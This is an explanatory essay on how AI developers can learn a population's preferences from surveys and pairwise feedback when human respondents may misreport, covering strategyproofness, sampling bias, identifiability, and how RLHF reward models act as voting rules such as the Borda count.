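# Learning a population's preferences for AI alignment when respondents may misreport them

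## The problem and the concepts needed to follow it

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with what people intend and value. In much of this work, developers and researchers show many respondents a system's outputs, or ask them directly how it should behave, and use the answers to train or instruct the system. Respondents disagree, so the developer has to combine their answers into one policy. If respondents know how the developer will use their answers, some may misreport their preferences to shift the policy toward what they want. Determining what the developer can still learn about the population's preferences is partly a problem for statistics and partly one for social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into collective decisions.

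The problem arises even in a survey with a single question, such as how cautious an AI assistant should be with risky requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 the assistant answers every request, and at 1 it refuses any request that carries a risk, so it refuses a nurse who asks about the lethal dose of a painkiller just as it would refuse a poisoner. Presumably most people want a value somewhere in between, but not all the same one.

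### From an answer to the assistant's behaviour

A respondent who would like the assistant best at 0.7 has an *ideal point* of 0.7, and she likes an outcome less the further it lies from 0.7 in either direction. The number she enters on the survey's slider is her *report*, which may or may not be 0.7. The *preference distribution*, F, describes how ideal points are spread across the population, where F(x) is the share of people whose ideal point is at or below x. If F(0.5) = 0.4, then 40% of people would be happiest with an assistant at 0.5 or lower. The developer wants to know F, but the dataset contains only reports.

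An *aggregation rule* is the procedure that turns the reports into one outcome. The mean rule gives the average report, and the median rule gives the middle report when they are sorted by size. Suppose the developer applies the mean rule to 10,000 reports and gets 0.62. The developer could turn this number into behaviour by expressing it in written principles, like those that members of the public have helped choose in projects such as Collective Constitutional AI, or by training the assistant until its refusals match that level of caution. Either way, the result affects every user, including those who never answered the survey.

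Respondents who judge language models typically choose between two outputs rather than set a slider. The standard way to use their choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), now one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. The developer trains a language model that can follow a user's questions, collects human preferences and fits a *reward model* to them, and then adjusts the language model by reinforcement learning so that its outputs earn high scores from the reward model. A reward model is a function that assigns a score r to each possible output. In the usual version, named after Bradley and Terry, the probability that a person prefers output A to output B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), and fitting the model means looking for the scores that make the recorded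 choices most probable. If 73% of respondents prefer a guarded reply about sleeping pills to a frank one, then on that comparison alone the guarded reply scores about one point higher. The other 27% get no scores of their own. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that fitting one reward model to people who disagree is more than statistical estimation. It also settles the disagreement, so it acts as an aggregation rule whether or not anybody chose it as one.

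### Equilibrium and strategyproofness

The choice of rule affects what respondents have reason to report. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with ratings from 0 to 10 that carries over to the caution scale. If three respondents have ideal points of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6 and all report honestly, the mean is 0.5. If the respondent at 0.3 enters 0 instead, the mean falls to 0.4, which is closer to what she wants. This is *strategic misreporting*, an untrue report given to move the outcome towards one's own preference. It is also *exaggeration*, because 0 is more extreme than 0.3.

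An *equilibrium* is a set of reports from which no respondent can gain by changing only her own. The honest reports in the example are therefore not an equilibrium under the mean rule, but the reports 0, 0.9 and 0.9 are. They average 0.6, which is the outcome two of the respondents want, and the third, who wants a lower outcome, already reports the lowest value on the scale. None of the three reports her ideal point. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use the same concept in *The Battling Influencers Game* to analyse what suppliers of training data gain by exaggerating when a system averages their input. However, equilibrium describes people who anticipate one another well, which actual survey respondents may not do.

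*Strategyproofness* is a stronger requirement than the existence of an honest equilibrium. A rule is strategyproof if no respondent can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Under the median rule, the three honest reports give 0.6, and the result is still 0.6 if the respondent at 0.3 reports 0 instead. Conitzer and colleagues add that the median rule is strategyproof only if each respondent's sole aim is to bring the median closer to her own ideal point. This condition excludes, for example, someone who also wants to be seen taking a stand.

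*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) defines strategyproofness for RLHF, where a respondent misreports by choosing between outputs as a person with different preferences would. The definition compares expected results because even an honest respondent's choices are partly random. The paper also defines a weaker property, under which a respondent may gain from misreporting, but by no more than some number ε. When ε is small, the rule is *approximately strategyproof*.

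With n respondents on a scale from 0 to 1, one report can move the mean by at most 1/n, which is 0.01 for 100 respondents and 0.0001 for 10,000. The mean rule is therefore approximately strategyproof in any large survey, because one person can gain very little by misreporting. But pushing a slider to the end takes no effort, so respondents may do it even for a very small gain, and if thousands push in the same direction, the mean moves a long way.

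### Four sources of error

Survey results can differ from the truth for reasons unrelated to strategy, and it helps to consider these reasons separately. In a population where half the people have an ideal point of 0.3 and half have one of 0.7, the true mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 0.2. The table gives the error in the estimated mean for this population under four separate assumptions.

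| Source of error | Assumption | Error with 100 respondents | Error with 10,000 respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few respondents | An honest random sample | about ±0.02 | about ±0.002 |
| Unrepresentative respondents | People at 0.7 are twice as likely to answer as people at 0.3 | +0.067 | +0.067 |
| Careless answers | One respondent in ten picks 1 without reading | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Strategic misreporting | One in five of the people at 0.7 reports 1 | +0.03 | +0.03 |

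The figures for too few respondents are standard errors. The standard error of a mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of respondents, so a sample 100 times as large has a standard error one tenth the size. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is 0.2/√100 = 0.02 for 100 respondents and 0.2/√10,000 = 0.002 for 10,000. About 95% of random samples give a mean within two standard errors of the true one, or between 0.46 and 0.54 for the small survey and between 0.496 and 0.504 for the large one. The figures with a plus sign are average errors, which do not shrink as the sample grows.

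Even very large surveys can be badly wrong. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three surveys with official counts of first doses of COVID-19 vaccine. One survey, which recruited through Facebook, had about 250,000 responses a week, yet by May 2021 it overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points. Another, a panel with about 1,000 responses per wave, recruited by post from a random sample of addresses. It tracked the official figures well, and its 95% intervals contained them in 10 of 11 waves. The researchers calculated that, for one month, the Facebook survey was about as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports the same pattern in India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 respondents overestimated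 uptake by 37% on average and a designed survey of 2,700 by 14%.

Bradley and colleagues explain the failure with an identity. The error in a sample mean equals ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ, where N is the size of the population, n the number of respondents, σ the standard deviation of the true values, and ρ the correlation between a person's value and whether the survey recorded that person's answer. Suppose that 250,000 out of 250 million people answer the caution question, that σ is 0.2 and that ρ is only 0.005. The square root is then about 32 and the mean is off by about 0.03, which is about 80 times the standard error. Ten times as many respondents from the same channel would not help much, because as long as cautious people remain twice as likely to answer, ρ rises while the square root falls, and the bias stays the same.

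Careless answers come from people who do not attend to the question. Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026), in *More than just noise*, put typical rates at 8% to 12%. In their sample of 1,112 students in Turkey, 126 failed an item that told them to tick "neutral". The careless students' answers did not cancel out, but were consistent with a tendency to agree with any statement. Even random answers pull the estimate towards the middle of the scale. If the true mean were 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one respondent in ten picked a number at random, the survey would average 0.68.

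Respondents who pay attention can still be confused. If one takes "risky" to mean dangerous to the user and another takes it to mean illegal, they are answering different questions. The University of Stirling's *AI-megeddon* (2023), a short blog post, cites decades of research on stated preferences showing that answers change with superficial changes in wording and change too little when the substance changes. Some people also have no opinion until a survey asks for one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this is common in AI feedback on contested values. In two datasets, they found that removing the annotators with the least consistent answers reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. Removing pure noise would have left the average ratings roughly unchanged, so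 the inconsistent annotators evidently lean in some direction. It is harder to say whether the remaining annotators represent the population any better, since a filter for inconsistency may also remove a particular sort of person.

Strategic misreporting is different because the respondent knows her ideal point, reads the question carefully and deliberately gives a false answer. Attention checks will not catch her, and neither will repeated questions if she exaggerates by the same amount each time. Even a perfectly representative sample may well include her. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that existing methods for learning from people with diverse preferences typically assume honest feedback.

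When respondents misreport, a larger survey can make the developer more confident in a wrong estimate. In the table's example of strategic misreporting, the mean report is 0.53, but the true mean is 0.50. With 100 respondents, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.48 to 0.58 and still contains the true mean. With 10,000, it runs from 0.525 to 0.535 and excludes it.

### Identifiability and the central question

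*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) separates statistical imprecision, which vanishes as the sample grows, from what economists call identification problems, which remain at any sample size and call for better data or stronger assumptions. The distinction goes back to Koopmans, who in 1949 proposed a thought experiment in which the researcher knows the exact probability distribution of the observations, as if from an infinite sample. Whatever is still unknown is an identification problem.

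A quantity is *identifiable* if an unlimited amount of the given kind of data would determine it uniquely. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) gives the usual definition for statistical models, which is roughly that different values of the quantity must always produce different distributions of data.

Manski explains the idea with skipped questions, which can make identification fail on the caution scale even when everyone who answers is honest. Suppose 80% of a random sample answer, and half of them report 0.5 or less. Then people who answered and want a caution level of 0.5 or less make up 40% of the population. The 20% who skipped might all want 0.5 or less too, or none might, so F(0.5) lies between 0.4 and 0.6. With a million more respondents, we could estimate the two ends of that range more precisely, but the gap between them would remain. Manski calls such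 a quantity *partially identified*, meaning that the data rule out some values but don't single out one.

Misreporting makes this issue harder to resolve. Suppose every member of the population has answered and the developer knows exactly what share reported each value from 0 to 1. Those shares are the preference distribution F if everyone was honest, but if some respondents misreported, the shares also depend on the aggregation rule and on what respondents expected one another to do. If two populations with different preferences can then produce the same reports at every sample size, the developer can never learn from more data of the same kind which population answered. A developer who plans to apply the median rule needs to know only the median ideal point, so for that developer the problem arises only if two populations with different medians could produce the same reports.

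## How preferences are collected from large samples

Whether a developer can learn people's preferences depends partly on what it asks them. To find out a large sample's views on AI behaviour, researchers have asked people to choose between two accidents, rate a chatbot's replies, vote on written rules or explain their values in an interview. These designs differ in how much an answer reveals. They also differ in how the researchers used the answers, which affects whether respondents had any reason to misreport.

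### Choices between two accidents

By far the largest of these samples comes from the Moral Machine, a website where anyone could judge what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid killing someone. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Participants chose to visit the site rather than being selected by the researchers. The team calls the site a "serious game" and made it available in ten languages.

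In one scenario the car's brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it kills three elderly people crossing on a red light, and if it swerves, it kills its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer, and after 13 such choices they can choose to fill in a survey about themselves. The scenarios vary nine factors, including the number, age, sex and social status of the people at risk.

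For each factor, the researchers estimated how much more often respondents spare a character with some attribute than a character without it, averaging over everything else in the scenario. The gap between young and old was 49 percentage points, one of the largest. Such a figure shows the sample's average leaning but not how preferences are distributed. The gap would be 49 points whether everyone leaned towards the young to the same moderate degree or about half the respondents always spared the young and the rest ignored age.

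Edmond Awad, one of the researchers behind the Moral Machine, has said that its original purpose was purely descriptive (*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, 2022). He and some colleagues nevertheless joined a proposal to automate decisions with the same data. In that proposal, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues took about 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million people, roughly 14 each, and fitted a separate model to each person. Each model gives an outcome x a score μ(x), a weighted sum of features such as how many people survive and how old they are. The probability that the person prefers x to y is Φ(μ(x) − μ(y)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so if x scores one point higher than y, the person chooses x about 84% of the time.

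The researchers then averaged the individual models into a single one, which scores the options in any new dilemma. Formally, the last step is a vote among the preferences that the averaged model implies, but Noothigattu and colleagues prove that it hardly matters which voting rule the car uses. The option with the highest score wins or ties for first place under any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for rising in someone's ranking.

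The averaging therefore determines the outcome, which can differ from what most respondents would choose. Suppose a car can save either two adults or one child, and three respondents each give one point per life saved. Two of them add half a point if the life is a child's, so they score the adults at 2 and the child at 1.5. The third adds 6 points and scores the child at 7. The average bonus for a child is (0.5 + 0.5 + 6)/3 ≈ 2.33, so the averaged model scores the child at 3.33 and the car saves the child, although two of the three respondents would have saved the adults. A respondent with extreme weights has extra influence, and *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines what happens when people answer strategically.

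### Ratings of a chatbot's replies

In work on language models, respondents more often judge text that a system has written. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants were born in 75 countries, all spoke English, and earned £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. They talked with 21 language models about subjects they chose. Each participant was asked to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something controversial where they lived.

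Up to four models replied to each opening message. The participant rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but did not show her the number. The conversation then continued with the model she had rated highest.

A slider, unlike a choice between two replies, can capture how strongly someone prefers one to the other. However, one person's 80 may mean the same as another person's 60, so Kirk and colleagues compared the 21 models using only which of two replies a participant had rated higher, and treated small gaps in ratings as ties. They then imagined someone moving at random from model to model, more likely to move to a model that often beats the current one, and ranked the models by how much time she would spend at each. No model came close to pleasing everybody, and in the US sample even the model people chose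 most often had only a 45% chance of receiving the top rating in an opening round.

PRISM is a public dataset, so its effect on AI systems depends on who trains with it. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues trained models on ratings they collected themselves. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, aiming for a balance of gender, age, ethnicity and political views. Each person read five replies to prompts about gender and rated every reply for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, on a five-point scale from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree". This produced 27,375 ratings. On average three people rated each reply, and in 85% of cases they did not all give the same rating.

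To find out how much the handling of disagreement among raters matters, the researchers combined the same toxicity ratings in several ways and trained models on each version. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority verdict. Keeping the five-point scale reduced toxicity about 22% more than collapsing it into two categories. The exact percentages depend on the judgement of the language model used to measure toxicity, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time. Still, taking a majority vote before training evidently discards information that would have changed the model.

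### Written principles put to a vote

With ratings, the developer has to guess why people liked one reply better than another. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, the developer instead states the reasons in advance as a list of principles, called a constitution. A language model applies these principles to compare possible outputs, and the comparisons are used as training data.

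In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to supply the principles. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and geography, but it could not match them on race. The researchers screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI, because such people had given unusable data in a pilot. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and demands that a constitution could not meet, such as keeping up with current events.

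To choose among these statements, Huang and colleagues wanted a rule that would protect minorities. They used software to sort the voters by voting pattern into groups of 708 and 386. They then scored each statement by its *group-aware consensus*, which is the estimated share of one group that agrees multiplied by the estimated share of the other. If 86% of each group agree, the score is 0.86 × 0.86 ≈ 0.74. If 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agree, 86% of all voters still agree, but the score is only 0.95 × 0.70 ≈ 0.67. The researchers took statements from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so of these two example statements, only the one with even support would enter the constitution.

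The team merged similar statements and rewrote each as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". It then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. The constitutions shared about half their concepts, but the public's put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias than the other in all nine social categories of a standard test, and the two did about equally well at mathematics and general knowledge.

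These results show that the public's constitution had an effect, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model obeyed it. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, notes that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained in this way follows a particular principle. The researchers also used a good deal of judgement between the votes and the training, deciding which statements to remove, which to merge and where to stop.

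### Values drawn from interviews

Some statements that won agreement on Polis were so vague that it is hard to say what people were agreeing to. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, give "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing" as examples. Their alternative, moral graph elicitation, begins with a chatbot showing a participant a message that a user might send to an AI system, such as a request for advice about an abortion, and interviewing her about what matters in answering it. The interview produces a *values card*, which describes what she would pay attention to when choosing a reply. One value from the abortion case was whether the reply encourages the user to make her own choice without imposing any other agenda.

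Participants then compare pairs of values and say which is wiser in that situation. Their judgements form the *moral graph*, a network in which each link runs from one value to another that people consider wiser in the same context. A minority's value can rank highest because people can endorse values they did not hold at the start. In the trial, values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked highest, although the researchers had not marked anyone as an expert beforehand.

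Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive messages. About 89% of participants said the process had represented them well, and a similar share considered the final graph fair even if their own value had not come out as the wisest. One of the researchers' requirements for such a method is that its result should be hard for a resourceful outsider to influence. They left training a model on the graph to future work.

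### What respondents knew and what changed

| Study | Respondents | Question | Aggregation rule | Effect on a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues | More than 2.3 million visitors to an open website | Which of two accidents is preferable? | Average effect of each factor | None intended |
| Noothigattu and colleagues | 1.3 million of the same visitors | The same | Average of individual models | An experimental decision system |
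| Kirk and colleagues | 1,500 people from Prolific | How good is this reply, on a slider? | Ranking from pairwise wins | None directly, but the data are public |
| Ali and colleagues | 1,095 people from Prolific | Do you agree that the reply is toxic, helpful and so on? | Several, for comparison | Several models trained |
| Huang and colleagues | 1,002 US adults from a survey company | Do you agree with this principle? | Product of agreement in two groups | One model trained |
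| Klingefjord and colleagues | 500 Americans, a representative sample | What matters here, and which value is wiser? | Network of judgements | None yet |

A person who believes that her answer changes nothing cannot expect to gain by misreporting, so it matters what respondents knew about these effects. Huang and colleagues told participants that their input would produce rules for training an AI chatbot, and that they wanted it to behave in line with the public's values. Ali and colleagues told theirs that the ratings would help train future language models. For anyone who believed the instructions, both were *consequential surveys*, in which respondents think that their answers may affect what is done. PRISM's participants also wrote instructions for an AI system, but that question was posed as a hypothetical, beginning with "Imagine". Visitors to the Moral Machine used a site built to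 study human judgement, and those who came before 2017 could hardly have foreseen a voting system based on their answers.

In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in different parts of the world how its models should behave. It compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the behaviour it intends, and revised the document on some of the points where the two differed. The Global AI Dialogues asked people about AI in education, public services and culture. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) reports that participants in different countries broadly agreed that accessibility was important. But when the subject was education, Nigerian participants took the word to mean the quality of the output, while Japanese and German participants took it to mean personalisation.

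Although this kind of agreement is easy to write into a document, it is hard to turn into behaviour. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also observe that developers had not yet applied the newer methods for handling conflicting preferences to any widely available model.

### Who answers, and how much each answer counts

In a simple random sample, every member of the population has the same chance of selection. None of the projects above quite achieves this. Researchers using Prolific can only choose among people who have signed up to do paid studies online. For the UK and the US, Kirk and colleagues set quotas that matched census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, but still found some skew in the samples. The Moral Machine had no quotas. In the 130 countries compared, the number of respondents ranged from 101 to 448,125, so simply pooling the answers would give the country with the most respondents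 more than 4,000 times the influence of the country with the fewest, whatever their populations. Only about a fifth of the visitors filled in the survey about themselves, so for the others an analyst has a rough location but not an age, sex or income.

If the analyst does know these characteristics, weighting can correct some of the imbalance. Suppose that half of a population is under 45, but an online survey about the caution scale attracts 800 people under 45 and only 200 older ones. The younger respondents report 0.4 on average and the older ones 0.7, so the plain mean is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.46. The analyst gives each respondent a weight equal to her group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample, which is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for a younger respondent and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for an older one. The weighted mean is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55, which is what a balanced sample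 would have given.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 1,000²/(800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 640, so the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 640 answers in a balanced sample. Weighting also assumes that the older people who answered resemble the older people who did not. If people over 45 who avoid online surveys are more cautious, and the true average for the whole age group is 0.8, the population mean is 0.6 but the weighted estimate is still 0.55.

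Weighting also cannot separate honest reports from exaggerated ones. If a tenth of the older respondents have an ideal point of 0.7 but report 1, the plain mean rises by 0.006. The weighted mean rises by 0.015 because it counts each older respondent four times as much as a younger one.

Kirk and colleagues tested how much the choice of respondents matters for the people affected by the result. They repeatedly drew a small panel from the US sample, let it pick the language model with the highest average rating, and calculated how well that model suited the rest of the sample. Representative panels of 100 people made better choices than panels of 10. Panels of 100 men generally served women and non-binary people worse than mixed panels did. Panels of 100 white people did better than representative panels on the average for the whole population but left non-white people worse off, which a developer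 who looked only at the average would not notice.

### How the question shapes the answer

Every scenario in the Moral Machine has two possible answers, so a respondent who thinks a car should ignore age cannot say so and must choose one group. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray objected in 2020 that these forced choices make people seem more willing to discriminate than they are. When they offered a third option, in which the car treats the two groups equally, most people chose it.

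The objection matters for policy. In 2017 a German ethics commission proposed rules for automated driving that prohibit any distinction by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues describe this as a clear clash with the public's strong preference for sparing the young, and warn policymakers to expect a backlash. If many respondents would have preferred equal treatment, the 49-point gap greatly overstates the clash. The forced choices may still show which way people lean when they must decide, but they cannot show how many people would rather not decide by age.

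An open-ended question removes this restriction. The PRISM survey asked its 1,500 participants to describe in their own words how an AI system should behave, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale classified the answers by the values they mention. Truthfulness was the most common, mentioned by 49% of respondents, and no other value was mentioned by as many as a quarter. People meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted claims with sources, others wanted the consensus of experts, and a few wanted views that are unpopular or politically incorrect. Respondents also disagreed on other matters, such as whether AI should seem human. Of the 229 people who mentioned this, 131 wanted it to, 76 did not, and the rest had mixed feelings. Many respondents attached conditions, for example that the system should avoid abusive language unless the user asks for it. Someone choosing between two replies cannot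 state such a condition, so the reward model fitted to her choices would have to infer it from the situations in which she chose differently.

Open answers record only what comes to mind. The same participants rated the importance of various qualities on a slider from 0 to 100, and their average ratings for factuality, fluency and helpfulness were all between 86 and 89. So almost everyone considers factual replies important, and the 49% figure for unprompted mentions of truthfulness understates how many people care about it.

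The wording of the open question also influenced the answers. It suggested that an AI system might behave differently in professional work and in storytelling, and people often drew this distinction. The classification of the answers is uncertain too, because two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

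A small change in how a scenario is described can change people's answers, even when the answer options stay the same. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) asked 1,002 US adults about a runaway mine train that would kill four miners unless someone diverted it towards one. When the story featured a human repairman, 71.1% thought it permissible to divert the train, and the figure was the same for a repair robot. It fell to 61.8% when the story added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot.

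The difference was larger for the question of what should happen. Of the people who read about the robot alone, 78.7% said it should divert the train, but only 65.3% said engineers should program it to do so. For a developer these are the same decision, since a robot diverts trains only if somebody has built it that way. Respondents may therefore express more support for a policy when asked what the machine should do than when asked what the developer should do, even if they all answer honestly and carefully.

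### Simulated respondents

Some researchers now replace human respondents with language models, which they instruct to answer as a person of a certain age, sex and political outlook would. This is much cheaper than surveying people. *Prompts to Proxies* (Wang, Khoo and Wang, 2026) approximates the results of American opinion surveys for about $0.80 per survey. However, its method selects and weights the simulated respondents to match real people's combined answers to some of the questions, so somebody still has to survey real people first. Without this step, the results can be badly wrong. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (Chapala, Mironov and Deng, 2025) simulated 5,441 people to match the respondents of a US election survey. On racial diversity and drug addiction, the model GPT-4.1-mini gave nearly the same answer for every simulated person, while the real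 respondents differed widely. Simulation can therefore lose the spread of opinion on sensitive questions, which a developer needs to learn the distribution of preferences. Simulated respondents also have no stake in how the resulting system behaves, so their answers are not evidence of whether real people would exaggerate.

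## What a large sample reveals when everyone answers honestly

Suppose a random sample of the population answers the caution question, and everyone reads it carefully and reports her ideal point. The share of reports at or below each value then estimates F. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with 95% probability this estimate is off by no more than 0.136 anywhere on the scale for 100 respondents, and by no more than 0.014 for 10,000, whatever the distribution of preferences. A larger sample therefore solves the problem when everyone answers honestly on a slider. Choices between two outputs, the usual data for RLHF, give the developer less information, and some of what is missing can't be recovered at any sample size.

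### How one reward model combines different people

The Bradley–Terry model gives each output a score and predicts people's choices from the gap between two scores. These gaps add up. If 73% of people choose A over B and 73% choose B over C, both gaps are about 1, so the gap between A and C is about 2 and the model predicts that 88% will choose A over C. A population that mixes different kinds of people generally won't behave like this, though one person whose choices vary a little at random might.

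The nurse who asks about the lethal dose of a painkiller could get a frank answer, a guarded answer with warnings, or a refusal. Suppose 60% of respondents rank the frank reply first, the guarded one second and the refusal last, while the other 40% rank the guarded reply first, the refusal second and the frank reply last. A developer who shows every pair equally often will find that 60% prefer the frank reply to the guarded one, 60% prefer it to the refusal, and everyone prefers the guarded reply to the refusal. With the refusal's score set at 0, the scores that best fit these choices are 1.24 for the frank reply and 1.55 for the guarded one. The fitted model therefore predicts that 58% of people will choose the guarded reply over the frank one, although 60% prefer the frank one.

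The reward model has ranked the replies by the *Borda count*, a voting rule. A reply's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen respondent prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. The frank reply scores (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6, the guarded reply (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7 and the refusal (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that this always happens when the developer has unlimited comparisons and every reply can have any score. The fit is best when no small change to any reply's score would improve it, and at that point each reply's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual one. In the example, the model predicts that the guarded reply wins 58% of the time against the frank reply and 82% against the refusal. Both figures are wrong, but their average of 70% is correct. Since a higher score raises a reply's predicted win rate against every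 opponent, the reply with the higher average must have the higher score. The underlying equation goes back to Ernst Zermelo in 1929, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated the result for RLHF in 2024.

Nothing in the three scores shows that the respondents fall into two groups, or that most of them like the frank reply best. Whether the guarded reply ought to win is a matter of opinion. It is nobody's last choice, and the Borda count favours replies that are broadly acceptable. Critics of the rule answer that it rewards blandness, because a distinctive reply that many people love and many others hate will score poorly. (The Borda count is also easy to manipulate, but that does no harm while everyone is honest.)

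Reinforcement learning can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in behaviour. In the idealised version of RLHF, a reply's probability after training is proportional to its probability before training times e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If the frank and guarded replies were equally likely before training, the 0.31 gap in their scores makes the guarded reply 1.4 times as likely as the frank one when β is 1, and 21 times as likely when β is 10.

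Many developers keep only the majority's choice in each comparison before fitting the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many others they beat by majority vote. The frank reply beats both of the others, so it would now come first. This step looks like routine data cleaning, but it changes which reply the assistant prefers, even with the same respondents and answers.

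### Paraphrases, shared features and cycles

A reply's Borda score also depends on which other replies are on the list. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so the developer might collect four wordings of the frank reply, one guarded reply and one refusal. If respondents are indifferent between the four wordings, each wins half its contests against the other three, and its score is (3 × 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/5 = 0.54. The guarded reply now faces the frank one four times, so its score drops to (4 × 0.4 + 1)/5 = 0.52, and the frank reply takes the lead even though nobody's preferences have changed.

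Ariel Procaccia, who worked on the survey by Halpern and colleagues, has proposed a correction with others that gives less weight to replies that closely resemble many others, so that adding another paraphrase hardly changes the scores. The developer must still choose how to measure similarity between replies, and the result depends on that choice.

A real reward model also cannot score each reply independently. It calculates scores from features of the text, using the same formula for all replies, and this can override even a unanimous preference. In the extreme case where length is the only feature, if respondents prefer the longer reply in most pairs, the fitted model will score longer replies higher everywhere, including in a pair where every respondent prefers the shorter one. Halpern and colleagues describe a 2024 proof by Luise Ge and others that such reversals can occur with many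 ways of fitting a reward that is a weighted sum of features. More respondents would not help, because the error comes from forcing one formula on all the comparisons.

Majority preferences can also form a loop, called a *Condorcet cycle*. If a third of respondents rank three replies A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. In this example, a Bradley–Terry model gives all three replies the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

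Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that some reward model matches the majority's preference on every pair of replies if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. They also show that when at least three respondents rank replies at random, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 very fast as the number of replies grows. This result holds when all rankings are equally likely and in many cases where some are more likely than others.

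It is less clear how far this applies to real opinion, because people don't rank replies at random. Almost everybody puts gibberish last, for instance. In the 1940s, the economist Duncan Black also showed that, ties aside, cycles cannot arise if the replies differ only in caution and each respondent likes a reply less the further it is from the level of caution she prefers. A cycle requires disagreement on more than one dimension, which is common enough when replies also differ in tone, length and content.

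### One answer per person, or two

In these examples the developer knew what share of people prefer each reply, but different distributions of preferences can produce the same shares. Suppose two populations choose between replies A and B. In the undecided population, each person picks A or B with equal probability every time she is asked. In the divided population, half the people always pick A and the other half always pick B. If each respondent answers once, both populations produce a 50–50 split, and surveying a million people only gives a more precise estimate of that split.

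Ten people who answer twice distinguish the two populations better than a million who answer once. In the undecided population, a person picks A both times with probability 1/4 and B both times with probability 1/4, so her answers match half the time. In the divided population, each person's answers always match. Ten people are enough to tell the populations apart with some confidence, because the chance that ten undecided people would all give matching answers is 1/2^10, or about one in a thousand.

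A developer who cares about fairness as well as averages has to know whether an even split comes from indifference or from opposed groups. Halpern and colleagues compare a reply that gives everyone a utility of 2 with a reply that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. (Utility is a number for how much someone values an outcome.) The average is 2 in both cases. *Nash welfare*, which multiplies people's utilities together, is higher for the first reply, because for two people 2 × 2 = 4 is more than 3 × 1 = 3.

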